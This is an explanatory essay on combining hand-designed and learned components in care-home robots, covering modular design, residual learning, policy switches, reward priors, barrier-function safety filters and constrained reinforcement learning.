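The table with 40 entries gives the wrong score to answering a call for help during Harbour House's quiet hour. A welcome visit scores +1 and an unwelcome one −1, and the resident and the busyness of the home stay the same throughout. Tea at eleven scores +1, tea at half past two scores −1, and answering a call for help at eleven scores +1. Moving tea from eleven to half past two lowers its score by 2, so the table must also lower the score for answering a call for help by 2, to −1. The robot therefore stays in the corridor while a resident who has fallen calls out.

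If a nurse corrects the robot, it receives a fourth score, +1, and no set of entries can fit all four scores. Ten thousand more visits wouldn't help, because the problem is the form of the table. A designer can fix it by giving the hour and the errand a joint table of 100 entries and keeping ten entries for each of the other two factors, for a total of 120. A joint table for every pair of factors would take 600 entries. Both totals are far below the 10,000 entries in a joint table of all four factors, so a designer who knows roughly which factors interact can avoid most of those entries.

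Exceptions to local customs, such as not knocking at the deaf resident's door, are interactions of this sort. Engineers at the factory can't easily guess which ones a particular home will have. As a partial remedy, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez suggest building in only the assumption that some simple structure exists and letting the robot learn what it is. This takes more data than building in the right structure, but it avoids committing the robot to a wrong one.

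Dividing a system into parts can also do harm that training time doesn't reveal. *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning* (2019) reports a small experiment with tasks on lists, in which a network trained in separate modules learned orders of magnitude faster than an undivided one. But the undivided network coped better with lists longer than those it had trained on.

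### Bryson's focused search

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Intelligence by Design*, Joanna Bryson (2001) treated all intelligence as search, including the search for what to do next. An agent with limited time and memory can't examine every option, so its search will probably fail unless something has already biased it towards the right answer. She argued that in machines this bias comes mainly from engineering.

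For learning, she drew on the mathematician David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, they show that no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over every way those cases could turn out. A robot that knows how ten residents like their tea has learned nothing about an eleventh unless it assumes that residents are alike in some respect. That assumption has to come from somewhere other than the ten observations.

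Experiments on animals suggest that their learning is focused too. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but not the other way around. Rats that became ill after drinking learned to avoid the water by its taste or smell, while rats that received shocks learned from sights and sounds. These biases are useful because a bad taste is a better sign of poison than a noise.

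In Behavior-Oriented Design, Bryson's method for building robots and other agents, the designer supplies the focus by hand. The designer divides the agent's abilities into modules. Each module contains the actions for one ability, the perception those actions need and whatever it has to remember. Learning can change the remembered values but not the program around them. The designer also writes plans, held in a separate module, that set the order and priority of behaviours in each context.

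Bryson's *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, a later paper, shows how this worked on a 16-sided wheeled robot. Its sonar sometimes made obstacles seem to jump nearer or farther away, so a module kept six recent readings and ignored a sudden change unless it persisted for two more. The bumpers detected things that the other sensors had missed, so another module stored the location of each collision. It discarded the location after a few yards, because by then the robot's estimate of its own position was too inaccurate for the memory to be useful. To learn its way around, the robot stored each place where it had to choose a direction and the choice it made, sometimes on a person's advice. In each case, Bryson had decided in advance what the robot would remember and for how long.

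At Harbour House, such a robot could have a module that learned when each resident likes to rest. A mistake in that module could not affect the robot's steering. But the robot could not take on a kind of duty for which it had no module, and Bryson acknowledges that hand-written plans prevent these agents from learning new tasks. She built a model that learned the priorities among several rules, as monkeys do in laboratory tests. That kind of learning takes a long time even with strong biases, so she did not expect it to become a standard part of agents that must act in real time.

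The evidence for Bryson's wider claim is circumstantial. A fair test of a design method would need many programmers trained in rival methods to build the same things, which was beyond a doctoral student's resources. She looked instead at the history of the field and found that researchers from several schools had gone back to writing plans by hand, including some who had first opposed it. She took this as a sign that hand design was still more useful than machine learning in the average case. That was a reasonable reading in 2001, but learned systems have since overtaken hand-written ones in vision and speech. Her point that learning needs a bias has held up better than her view of where machines get that bias.

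### Animals born competent and animals that learn late

*The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (Sloman and Chappell, 2005) compares the choices facing a robot's designer with the different solutions that evolved in animals. Biologists call a species such as deer precocial because its young are competent soon after birth, and a species such as humans altricial because its young are helpless at first. Sloman and Chappell apply the terms to skills as well as species, because most animals have some skills of each kind.

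An animal is better off being born with a skill if it has no chance to learn it, like a young blackcap that migrates alone for the first time. The same is true if failure may be fatal, as when a salmon doesn't recognise a predator, or if there is too little time to learn, as with a wildebeest calf that must keep up with the herd soon after birth. Learning is better when the surroundings vary unpredictably or include something the species has never met. But the brain needed for learning can use a lot of energy, about a fifth of the body's resting energy in humans, and parents have to guard and feed their young while they learn.

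Sloman and Chappell use robots that care for the elderly as a case for late learning, since the work varies widely and the robot can't keep going back for reprogramming. By their own criteria, though, such a robot seems to need both built-in and learned skills. The ability to avoid colliding with a frail resident should be built in, because the first failure could be fatal, while the robot should learn to observe a home's quiet hour, since such customs may differ between homes.

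They also conjecture that evolution has given the animals that learn most elaborate ways of learning. These animals experiment without any immediate reward, store small units of knowledge and action, and combine them into larger ones. An old demonstration program shows the benefit. At first it searches for a solution to a hard counting problem and gives up. After practising on easier problems and storing the useful sequences, it can solve the hard ones, because each step of its search can now use a whole stored sequence. The robot that pushed a bowl closer before pouring benefited similarly from recombining its skills.

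Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez compare the stages of building a robot with natural development, though they call the comparison weak. They liken mind design to evolution, factory training to early childhood, and learning on the job to learning as an adult. Their chapter also uses "evolution" for an extreme way of building robots, by automatic search with as little human insight as possible. That is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the comparison, where it stands for the phase in which people contribute most of their insight.

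The comparison breaks down in other places as well:

- **Inheritance.** Sloman and Chappell suggest that some animals must learn because their genes lack the space to encode everything an adult needs. A robot can start work with a copy of everything another robot has learned, so it has less need of a helpless childhood.
- **Who gets hurt.** A young animal's mistakes mostly endanger the animal itself and the parents who protect it. A care-home robot's mistakes endanger the residents, and the nurses have other things to do than act as its parents.
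- **The job.** Evolution fitted people to human lives. As Kaelbling noted, a robot may have to do a different range of jobs, so copying what people are born with might not give it the right start.
- **Authorship.** Nobody wrote the deer's ability to run. Search by trial and error over an immense time produced it, which shows that a strong starting point is useful but not that a designer has to supply it.

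### Can pretraining supply the structure instead?

Pretraining is also a long search that produces priors nobody wrote. A critic of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez can therefore accept that robots need priors but deny that engineers need to write them. A large model might even learn from its training data that objects persist.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez accept part of this. They would ask a pretrained model where to look for tea in a kitchen, or have it propose the steps of a job. But they wouldn't let it choose actions directly, and they want a separate model, which predicts how actions change the world, to check, repair or reject its suggestions. The critic would leave out this checking as well. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez grant in their conclusion that an enormous amount of data may in principle be enough to produce a general robot, so the disagreement is about how much data that would take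 and whether anyone can get it.

Some of the research on modular networks supports the critic's view. Boopathy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which dividing a network into modules was often not enough, because training did not match the modules to the parts of the task. They devised a learning rule that finds those parts itself, and it improved results on their artificial tasks and on a test with combined images. The network still needed the right structure, and people chose to make it modular, but nobody had to specify what each module should do. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) goes further and finds that a single undivided network can learn tasks from several different domains. It leaves open whether such a network has to develop modular parts.

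Black and colleagues' household model worked in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that the forecast that learning would need an intractable amount of data was too pessimistic for chores that take minutes. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, however, are thinking of robots that run a household for a month, and success at clearing a table is weak evidence that a robot could do that. The household model also has some designed structure, since its makers designed it to produce a subtask in words before moving. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI*, which summarises Kaelbling's views, suggests that this is part of a trend, with many developers bringing search and explicit reasoning back into learned systems.

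The theoretical arguments can't settle whether the structure should come from an engineer or from pretraining. Wolpert's theorems show that a learner needs some bias, and a pretrained model has plenty. The table with 40 entries saves data if the factors are separable, whether an engineer guessed this or a network learned it from recordings in other homes. For a network to learn it, someone must collect enough recordings of the right kind for pretraining. Chores are easy to record, but visits to a bedroom during a quiet hour are rarer, and residents may object to a camera.

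Pretraining also doesn't remove the need to learn on the job. It can give a robot general information about care homes, but the robot can't learn that Harbour House has a quiet hour until someone there tells it or reacts to a visit. This would be true even if engineers wrote no priors.

Engineers have better reasons than saving data for writing some priors by hand. A care home's manager can inspect a speed limit that an engineer has written. A model that drove slowly in every training recording may still speed up in a corridor unlike any of those recorded. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez add that separate parts are easier to update, because a robot can acquire a new skill without losing old ones, whereas a single trained network sometimes loses them. Hand-written rules carry the risk that made the 40-entry table fail, so they are much better suited to limits that engineers are confident will hold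 in every building than to knowledge such as what a drying rack looks like.

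## How are hand-made and learned parts joined in one robot?

After engineers decide which parts of a robot to write and which to train, they must decide how those parts share control. Suppose the robot at Harbour House is carrying tea along a corridor and meets a resident with a walking frame. A hand-made planner could call a learned skill for getting past her, or a learned correction could adjust a hand-made controller's route. A switch could give control to either a hand-made or a learned policy. Or a learned policy could steer alone, after training in which engineers scored it using a rule about how people keep their distance. Many robots combine several of these methods.

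### A planner that calls learned skills

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez sketch a household robot with ten modules, though they are not strongly committed to this list. One module turns camera images into a description of the objects and people in view, and another infers from speech and text what people want. Three memories cover places, objects and people. A store of goals holds pending jobs, unfinished plans and built-in norms. A "cognitive manager" selects a manageable problem and passes it to a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions. The last two control the motors and produce speech. Information also flows backwards. For example, when the robot needs a clean cup, the manager can direct the vision module to search for cups.

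The motor module is a collection of skills, some conventional and some learned. Each skill runs for a limited time and generally signals success or failure when it stops. To use a skill, the planner needs only a description of the conditions it requires and what it changes, not of how it works inside. To put a cup on a bedside table, the planner might choose the sequence move, pick up, move, place. It then searches for a grip, a place to stand and a path for the arm that work together without a collision. In the earlier example of the bowl, the planner could combine learned descriptions of pushing and pouring with hand-written ones of picking up, moving and placing, because they all had the same form.

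For a long job, the planner starts with a rough plan and works out the details only for the next part. If there are too few eggs for a soufflé, the robot gives up the soufflé but keeps the plan to make dinner.

Because planning is slow, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez would use the planner's past solutions to train fast policies for common cases, which might include a daily tea round. When a check finds the situation unfamiliar, the planner takes over. According to *Teach and Grow*, a conventional controller is often the most reliable way to carry out a skill that engineers understand well.

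A planner makes bad choices when its descriptions leave out something important. One of the planners that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe handles uncertainty by dividing the cost of one attempt at an action by the probability that it succeeds. If picking up a glass takes ten seconds and works four times in five, the planner counts it as 12.5 seconds. This is correct only if the robot can try again after a failure as if nothing had happened, but a dropped glass may break. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez consider such shortcuts adequate mainly where no mistake is irreversible or very harmful. A plan with a branch for every outcome would be safer, but it takes far more computation.

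Their basic planning methods, like their formula for a good policy, have difficulty with people who react to the robot. Looking again and replanning works well if someone has moved a chair, but less well if a resident suddenly stops because the robot startled her.

Mengers, Sieler and colleagues, in *Stop Merging, Start Separating*, doubt that joining learned and hand-made parts will by itself make robots much better at handling objects. They argue that both learned and hand-made parts fail when they settle nearly the whole policy before the robot touches anything. They would fix a general template in advance and let the robot fill in the specifics during the job. A drawer template, for instance, specifies that a drawer slides along a line, and the robot finds the direction from the forces it feels as it pulls. With one demonstration per task, this approach succeeded 90 percent of the time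 on two benchmarks of long assembly and handling jobs.

This criticism applies to planners that need a complete model of the world, but much less to hybrid designs in general, since a template is a prior. The same division might suit customs. A robot could arrive at Harbour House assuming that some hours are quiet, and ask the staff which ones. However, the experiments involved only objects. A drawer resists immediately when the robot pulls it the wrong way, whereas a resident may put up with a badly timed visit without complaint.

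### A learned correction to a hand-made controller

In residual learning, engineers keep a controller that already works fairly well and train a second policy to adjust its output:

action = base(s) + correction(s)

One way to join the parts is to add a learned correction to the output of an existing controller. The controller stays fixed, and the correction usually comes from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both receive what the robot has sensed, and the robot carries out the sum of their outputs.

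Suppose the hand-made base passes people at 0.8 metres and the learned correction is allowed to shift this by up to 0.4 metres either way, so the robot can pass at any distance from 0.4 to 1.2 metres. If the correction starts at zero, the robot passes everyone at 0.8 metres on the first day. After some practice, the correction might be +0.3 for a resident with a wide walking frame, so the robot passes that resident at 1.1 metres. In a narrow corridor it might be −0.2, giving 0.6 metres, because a wider gap would push the robot against the wall.

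The correction can't go beyond its limit, so a resident who wants a gap of two metres will never get it, however often she complains. The limit also doesn't guarantee a gap of at least 0.4 metres. If the correction is already at −0.4 metres and the base overestimates a resident's distance by 0.3 metres, the real gap is only 0.1 metres. Guaranteeing a minimum distance would require accurate sensing and a separate limit on the robot's final action.

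In 2018, two teams introduced a method in which a network learns to correct a hand-made controller. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen, Kaelbling and colleagues (2018) set the network's last layer to zero so that the correction had no effect at first. They also began by training only the critic, which estimates future reward, because a poor critic could make a good controller worse. The training doesn't depend on how the controller works inside, so the controller can be any program. One of their simulated robots had a controller designed to push a block with high friction. When they cut the friction to less than a fifth of its original value, the controller pushed the block off the table. With a correction trained for a million steps, the robot moved the block to its target. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block.

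In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested a real robot arm on inserting a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-made controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, with or without a learned correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the correction, which took less than three hours to train.

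According to *Res-HIL* (2026), later teams often replaced the hand-made base with a policy trained on demonstrations. *Res-HIL* uses corrections from a person who steps in when the base fails, so the robot doesn't have to discover every correction by trial and error. In *CANDO* (2026), a correction to a fixed base policy raised a two-armed robot's average success rate on four tasks from 40 to 87.5 percent, although the objects always started in the same positions.

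Hand-made bases remain useful where engineers understand most of the problem. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Nobar, Rupenyan and colleagues (2026) added a learned correction to a hand-made controller for an arm that followed an object on a conveyor belt. During training, they limited the correction to 10 percent of each joint's maximum speed. They trained it entirely in simulation, but it reduced the real arm's average error from 1.1–1.4 millimetres to 0.3–0.7 millimetres.

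People's behavior is hard to simulate. In *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) added a learned correction to a hand-made base that treats the robot's goal as an attracting force and people as repelling forces. They first trained the correction for 100,000 simulated episodes with two pedestrians who made way for the robot. Then they put the real robot among two people who walked as if it weren't there. The simulated training had prepared the robot poorly for this setting. At first it collided with them in 60 percent of trials, partly because it tried to cross in front of them.

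The robot then practised for 100 episodes on its onboard computer. The pedestrians in these episodes were virtual, because people can't keep walking around a robot for hours. Success rose from 52 to 82 percent with virtual pedestrians, and from 40 to 60 percent with physical ones, as the robot learned to wait for people to pass. The improvement with physical pedestrians was six more successes in 30 trials, so chance may explain some of it. The robot still collided in the other 40 percent of these trials, which would be unacceptable in a care home.

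Residual learning can also make a robot perform worse while it is learning. In a later paper, *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues compared several ways of adapting a trained base policy. Residual learning ended with slightly more reward than their proposed method, but among 15 simulated pedestrians its performance dropped sharply for a time during training.

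Their alternative uses a diffusion policy, a model that turns random numbers into a movement. They kept this model fixed and trained a smaller policy to choose the numbers, so the robot selects among movements the fixed model can already produce. Robots trained this way learned to keep left or right of pedestrians and mostly kept their ability to reach the goal without a collision. The team supplied each rule by penalising violations, so the robot did not have to discover the custom. The pedestrians were simulated, even in the tests with a physical robot.

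Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *DR-MPC*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

action = α × avoidance + (1 − α) × path following

Engineers wrote the path follower, and the robot learned how to avoid people. The robot moved according to a weighted average of what the two parts proposed, and it also learned the weight α, between 0 and 1, to give avoidance. The weight started low, so at first the robot did almost exactly what the path follower proposed. In the engineers' version of residual learning, the robot instead added learned corrections to the path follower's proposals. These corrections started out random, so at first the robot matched the path follower only on average. After about two and a half hours of simulated data, residual learning succeeded in 21 percent of trials and the weighted average in 58 percent. A conventional avoidance program succeeded in 60 percent, but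 it had an advantage because the simulated people followed the same program.

On a real robot, the weighted average learned from 3.75 hours of driving data, which took about 15 hours to collect and process. In six test runs, it came too close to people an average of 0.3 times per loop, compared with 1.0 for a hand-made policy, and it reached the goal faster. The people in these tests knew the robot, and none of them stopped to stare at it or deliberately blocked its way.

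### A switch between two policies

A switch gives one policy full control at a time, and engineers can write the switching rule by hand. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that uses a simple conventional controller in easy situations, a learned policy in complex ones and a cautious policy in emergencies. In other systems the survey covers, the switch is learned. *When to Plan* (2026) also applies learning to the choice between quick reactions and slower planning.

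One way to train a switch is reinforcement learning, with the choice of policy as the action. But the robot observes only the result of the policy it chose. If it waits for a resident to pass and nothing goes wrong, it doesn't find out whether the learned policy would have got past her safely.

Another way is to measure whether a situation is familiar. Han and colleagues used this method during training, alongside their weighted average. Their software compares the network's internal representation of the current situation with those stored from earlier driving. In their simulations, a situation counts as unfamiliar if the hundredth closest match is farther away than the average distance between consecutive moments. In that case, a hand-made check projects the robot's proposed action and people's current movements two seconds ahead. If the robot would come too close to someone, a fallback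 policy picks the safe action from a fixed list that is closest to the one the path follower proposes.

A switch that wrongly picks the learned policy may frighten a resident, while one that wrongly picks the hand-made policy loses only a little time. Suppose the learned policy passes a resident five seconds faster than the hand-made one, and the care home considers frightening someone as bad as losing 500 seconds. The learned policy is then worth using only if it frightens residents less than once in 100 encounters. To choose well, the switch has to distinguish a risk of half a percent from one of two percent, which takes hundreds of comparable encounters, including some that went badly.

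Han and colleagues' simulations show that the right choice between the learned policy and the fallback can change as the robot learns. Early in training, 21 percent of the learned policy's actions that the check rejected led to a collision at the next step. By the end, only 5 percent did, so the check was rejecting many actions that would have caused no immediate harm. The fallback policy also caused some collisions. The learned policy would have collided too in 90 percent of those cases early on, but in only 3 percent by the end, so continuing to favor the fallback would have caused collisions that the learned policy could avoid. In this design, the fallback's influence faded because the software classed more than 95 percent of situations as familiar by the end of training.

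A switch also can't do better than the policies it chooses between, as Han and colleagues point out about earlier robots. If the hand-made policy always waits and the learned one passes too close, the robot can't pass slowly at a comfortable distance. A correction or a weighted average could produce that action.

A familiarity check is poor at detecting differences in customs. At half past two, the corridor at Harbour House looks much like the one at Elm House, so the check may classify the situation as familiar and let the robot follow its learned policy and take tea to a resident who is resting.

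### Prior knowledge in the training reward

Engineers can also put what they know into the reward and leave all the steering to the trained policy. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, did this with a rule-based model of how close an approaching agent can come before it makes someone uncomfortable. Psychologists had fitted the model's numbers to earlier experiments with people. For an agent and a person at distance d, the model calculates

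discomfort = (influence of agent × influence of person) / d²

Each influence has three parts:

influence = m × facing + n + 1.43 × body

"Facing" is the cosine of the angle between the direction someone faces and the line to the other, with negative values set to 0. It is 1 when they look straight at the other, falls to 0 when the other is directly to the side, and stays at 0 behind. The constant n applies in every direction. "Body" depends on the size of the body along the line between the two, with the body approximated as an ellipse. For the person, m is 0.438 and n is 0.630. For the agent, m is 0.321 and n is 0.856.

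Halving the distance therefore quadruples the discomfort. At the same distance, an agent facing a person causes 40 to 50 percent more discomfort from in front than from behind. The software divides each person's discomfort value by 10.18, caps the result at 1 and adds up the scores for everyone present. With distances in metres, the score for an agent and a person who face each other is about 0.2 at one metre and reaches the cap at a little under half a metre.

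During training, the agent moves in steps of 45 centimetres and receives a reward for each one:

reward = progress − 1 − 0.5 × discomfort

Progress is the distance gained towards the goal, measured in steps, and the 1 represents the energy used. Reaching the goal adds 500, and running out of time or leaving the area subtracts 500. Kou and colleagues print the discomfort term with a plus sign, but they explain it as a penalty, and their results are consistent with that. The formula stays fixed while the agent learns which way to step. Each training run took only 10,000 steps, but the team trained separately for scenes with one person and scenes with several.

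Thirty university students and staff aged 18 to 29 tested the result. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and stood in a scene, either alone or as one of three people, while a virtual agent walked past with audible footsteps. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5 in 49 scenes, with three navigation methods in each. RLSLM averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points higher than the better of two rule-based methods. It scored higher than both methods in one-person scenes and in three-person scenes.

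Changing the reward changed the agent's behaviour as the model predicts. In 42 scenes with one person near the direct route, the full version passed in front of the person 5 times, compared with 23 times for the version without the facing term. When the team gave discomfort no weight, the agent took the shortest path, and when they raised the weight from 0.5 to 2, it made excessively wide detours. An engineer can therefore adjust how cautious the agent is by changing one number and retraining it.

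The comfort ratings are good evidence that people preferred RLSLM's routes, but not that learning was the reason. The two rival methods date from 2009 and 2011 and use different rules about distance. Kou and colleagues did not compare RLSLM with an end-to-end learned policy, or with an ordinary route planner using the same discomfort formula, which might have found equally comfortable paths without training. The people in the scenes also stood still, which avoids much of the difficulty of a care-home corridor.

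After training, the formula no longer affects the agent's steps. If the policy makes a mistake in a scene unlike those it practised in, nothing checks its action against the formula. A policy can also learn the wrong custom well. The deaf resident at Harbour House may want the robot to pass where they can see it, but the formula penalises passing in front more than passing behind. With a planner, staff might fix this by adding a note to the memory about people, whereas with a trained policy, engineers would have to change the reward and retrain it.

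The table compares the four approaches in their simplest forms.

| Approach | Data needed | Behaviour on arrival | Finding the cause of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner that calls learned skills | Demonstrations or practice for each learned skill, but none for every combination | Competent at jobs its skills cover, but slow in unfamiliar situations | Easiest, because a record can show the plan and the skill that failed |
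| Learned correction | From a few hours of practice on a narrow task to many thousands of simulated episodes among people | The same as the base if the correction starts at zero | Fairly easy to locate, because engineers can turn off the correction and repeat the test, but hard to explain |
| Switch | Training data for the learned policy, plus examples of when each policy does better | Mostly hand-made behaviour if the switch treats new situations as unfamiliar | Easy to see which policy was in control, but harder to tell whether the other would have done better |
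| Prior in the reward | Experiments with people to fit the rule, then simulated practice | Follows the rule as far as training succeeded, with no check afterwards | Hardest, because the fault may lie in the rule, its weight or the training |

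## How can a robot's learning be kept within fixed limits?

Engineers who want a firmer limit than a rule in the training reward can check each action just before the robot carries it out, constrain the training that produces the policy, or restrict what may change after delivery. They can use all three methods in one robot.

### Checking each action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a filter that takes the robot's state and the model's proposed action at every time step and returns the closest action that meets the safety requirement, so a safe proposal goes through unchanged. The filter applies to the robot's final action, whichever part of the software produced it, whereas the limit in residual learning applies only to the learned correction.

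Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. They showed that a robot that starts within the limit stays within it if its actions always satisfy a condition on how fast h falls. In its simplest form, the condition is

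rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a constant that engineers choose. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. At each step, the software solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Suppose a Harbour House resident is standing still in a corridor. The minimum distance is 0.5 metres and k is 1 per second. Then h is the distance minus 0.5, and the condition becomes

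closing speed ≤ 1 × (distance − 0.5)

| Distance to the resident | Highest permitted closing speed |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 metres | 1.0 metre per second |
| 1.0 metre | 0.5 metres per second |
| 0.6 metres | 0.1 metres per second |
| 0.5 metres | 0 |

If the policy outputs 0.4 metres per second throughout, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at 1.0 metre and cuts it to 0.1 at 0.6 metres. A robot that starts 1.0 metre away and always approaches as fast as the filter allows will be 0.68 metres away after one second, 0.57 after two and 0.52 after three, and will never reach 0.5. The filter limits only movement towards the resident, so it doesn't slow a robot that is moving directly away from her.

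A larger k lets the robot approach faster but makes it brake harder. With k at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from a distance of 1.0 metre, but it must slow down at 2 metres per second squared, four times as hard as before. That might be fine when the robot is carrying towels, but not when it is carrying tea.

This calculation assumes that the robot can set its speed directly. If the policy commands acceleration instead, its commands don't immediately change the closing speed, so the simple condition can't restrict them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these filters, points to extended barrier functions for such cases.

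If the resident is 1.0 metre away and walking towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second, the permitted closing speed is still 0.5, so the robot has to back away at 0.1. If a linen trolley is blocking its way, no available action satisfies the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's calculation can have no solution when safety requirements conflict with what the motors can do. For systems that follow linear equations, they derive tests that engineers can use to find out in advance where a solution exists. For other systems, engineers still need to choose a fallback. Stopping, the obvious choice, won't keep the resident half a metre away if she continues walking.

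Filters can also make a learned policy perform worse, because pushing a robot's arm around an obstacle can cause covariate shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this by collecting more diverse demonstrations, so that the model performs better after the filter intervenes.

### What a filter misses

The mathematical guarantee depends on h, which the software calculates from what the robot perceives. Suppose the robot's cameras overestimate distances by 0.2 metres. When the resident is 0.6 metres away, the filter uses a distance of 0.8 metres and permits 0.3 metres per second, three times the correct speed. The robot can continue towards her until the real distance is nearly 0.3 metres. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, they can raise the minimum distance to 0.7 metres. Raising it does not help if the vision software fails to detect her, because the filter then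 has no distance to check.

The distance filter also checks only distance. A robot that stays half a metre from everyone can still tell a resident that she smells, discuss her medication in front of her visitors or bring tea during the quiet hour. To filter rude remarks in the same way, engineers would need a number that measures how close a remark is to being rude. They could block a list of words, but the remark about medication contains no rude words and would be fine in private.

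Engineers can base a robot's limits on more than distance. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic limits, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. Such a limit might stop the robot from holding a full cup over a resident's hearing aids. It is still a limit on movement, and it works only if the robot recognises the hearing aids. Engineers must also decide whether any social rule should be a fixed limit.

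### Constraining the training

Engineers can also train the policy to avoid harm, so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions in the first place. In constrained reinforcement learning, each attempt produces a cost as well as a reward. Training looks for the policy with the

highest expected reward, provided that expected cost ≤ budget

where "expected" means averaged over many attempts. A common method gives each attempt the score

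reward − λ × cost

and adjusts the weight λ during training. If the average cost is over budget, the software raises λ, and if it is under, the software lowers λ. In RLSLM, by contrast, the weight on discomfort stayed fixed during training. With a fixed weight, engineers have to guess how large a penalty will produce the behaviour they want, whereas with a budget they state how much harm they will accept.

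Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, tried this on a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object somewhere in a set of rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. The team drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and looked for five kinds of trouble:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in narrow corners
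- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but that was no longer in view
- damaging fragile objects near the one it was handling
- knocking down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation generally added 1 to the cost, so the cost kept rising if a robot kept colliding. For comparison, the team used a model that had been rewarded only for succeeding at the task during reinforcement learning. They set the cost limit at 20 percent of the level where that model's cost had settled.

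| Task | Success, task reward only | Success, with a budget | Average cost, task reward only | Average cost, with a budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick one up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 84 percent and success rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that the adjustable weight led to more successes than any fixed penalty that kept the cost within the same limit.

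Hazards in the training scenes made the model much safer. When the team trained it in simple single rooms without them, its cost on the search task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5 percent. A budget limits only harms that are defined as costs and occur often enough in training. The simulated homes held household objects, so a robot could learn there to be careful with a vase, but not with a resident whose skin tears easily.

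The learned caution also weakened when the scenes looked different. For finding an object and picking it up, *SafeVLA* gives the cost in unchanged scenes as 8.084 in one part of the paper and 8.984 in another. New colours raised it to 15.337, still far below the comparison model's 43.4 in unchanged scenes. The team also ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot for one picking task. They describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation but give no success rate or cost for that test.

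### Why an average budget does not protect each person

Suppose a care home limits its robot to an average of 0.02 bumps per delivery, or 20 bumps in 1,000 deliveries. If 20 of those deliveries go to a resident with a wide walking frame, the robot could bump into her every time, touch nobody else and still be within the limit. A bump that spills tea also counts the same as one that breaks a hip, unless engineers have weighted them differently.

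Zhang and colleagues looked at individual runs as well as averages. The highest cost in any run of their model was about one thirty-fifth of the comparison model's highest. This suggests that the training also reduced the highest costs, although the budget didn't require it to.

An average cost can obscure how many runs include a violation. In a later experiment, reported in *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. On a navigation task from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a model trained with the *SafeVLA* method had an average cost of 1.82, almost the same as in the original experiment. By the stricter standard, it succeeded in only 59 percent of runs, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 86.5 percent for finding an object. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but we would expect a gap like this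 if many runs that reach the goal include a violation.

Tayal and Nambi replaced the average with a check, at each moment, of whether any policy could still avoid a violation. A robot rolling towards a resident 0.3 metres away fails this check if it needs 0.5 metres to stop, even though it hasn't touched her yet. During training, a second network learns to estimate the result of the check. Training rewards only progress on the task when this network estimates that the robot's action is safe, and only getting back to safety otherwise. The network's training examples came from an image-and-language model, which rated camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it.

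Tayal and Nambi ran 200 test episodes in each of five simulated settings. Their method reduced the total cost to less than half of *SafeVLA*'s and raised the average share of runs that reached the goal without a violation by 13 percentage points, but the share still ranged from only 32 to 68 percent across the settings. They don't claim a guarantee, because the second network's estimates can be wrong, and they haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

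Constrained training makes accidents rarer but can't rule them out. *VLSA* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that rely on reinforcement learning alone, and proposes adding explicit safety constraints while the model is running, without retraining it. The two approaches work well together because a policy that has learned to keep its distance needs less correction, so the safety constraints push it into unfamiliar positions less often.

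Constrained training is also a poor way to learn on site. The software raises λ only after the robot has done harm, which in a care home would mean bumps and broken cups. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that many constrained methods explore unsafely. It instead trains the robot inside a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action and how likely a collision would be. Accidents during this training happen in predicted video, but the robot will learn the wrong lesson wherever the predictions are wrong.

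### Freezing parts and forgetting skills

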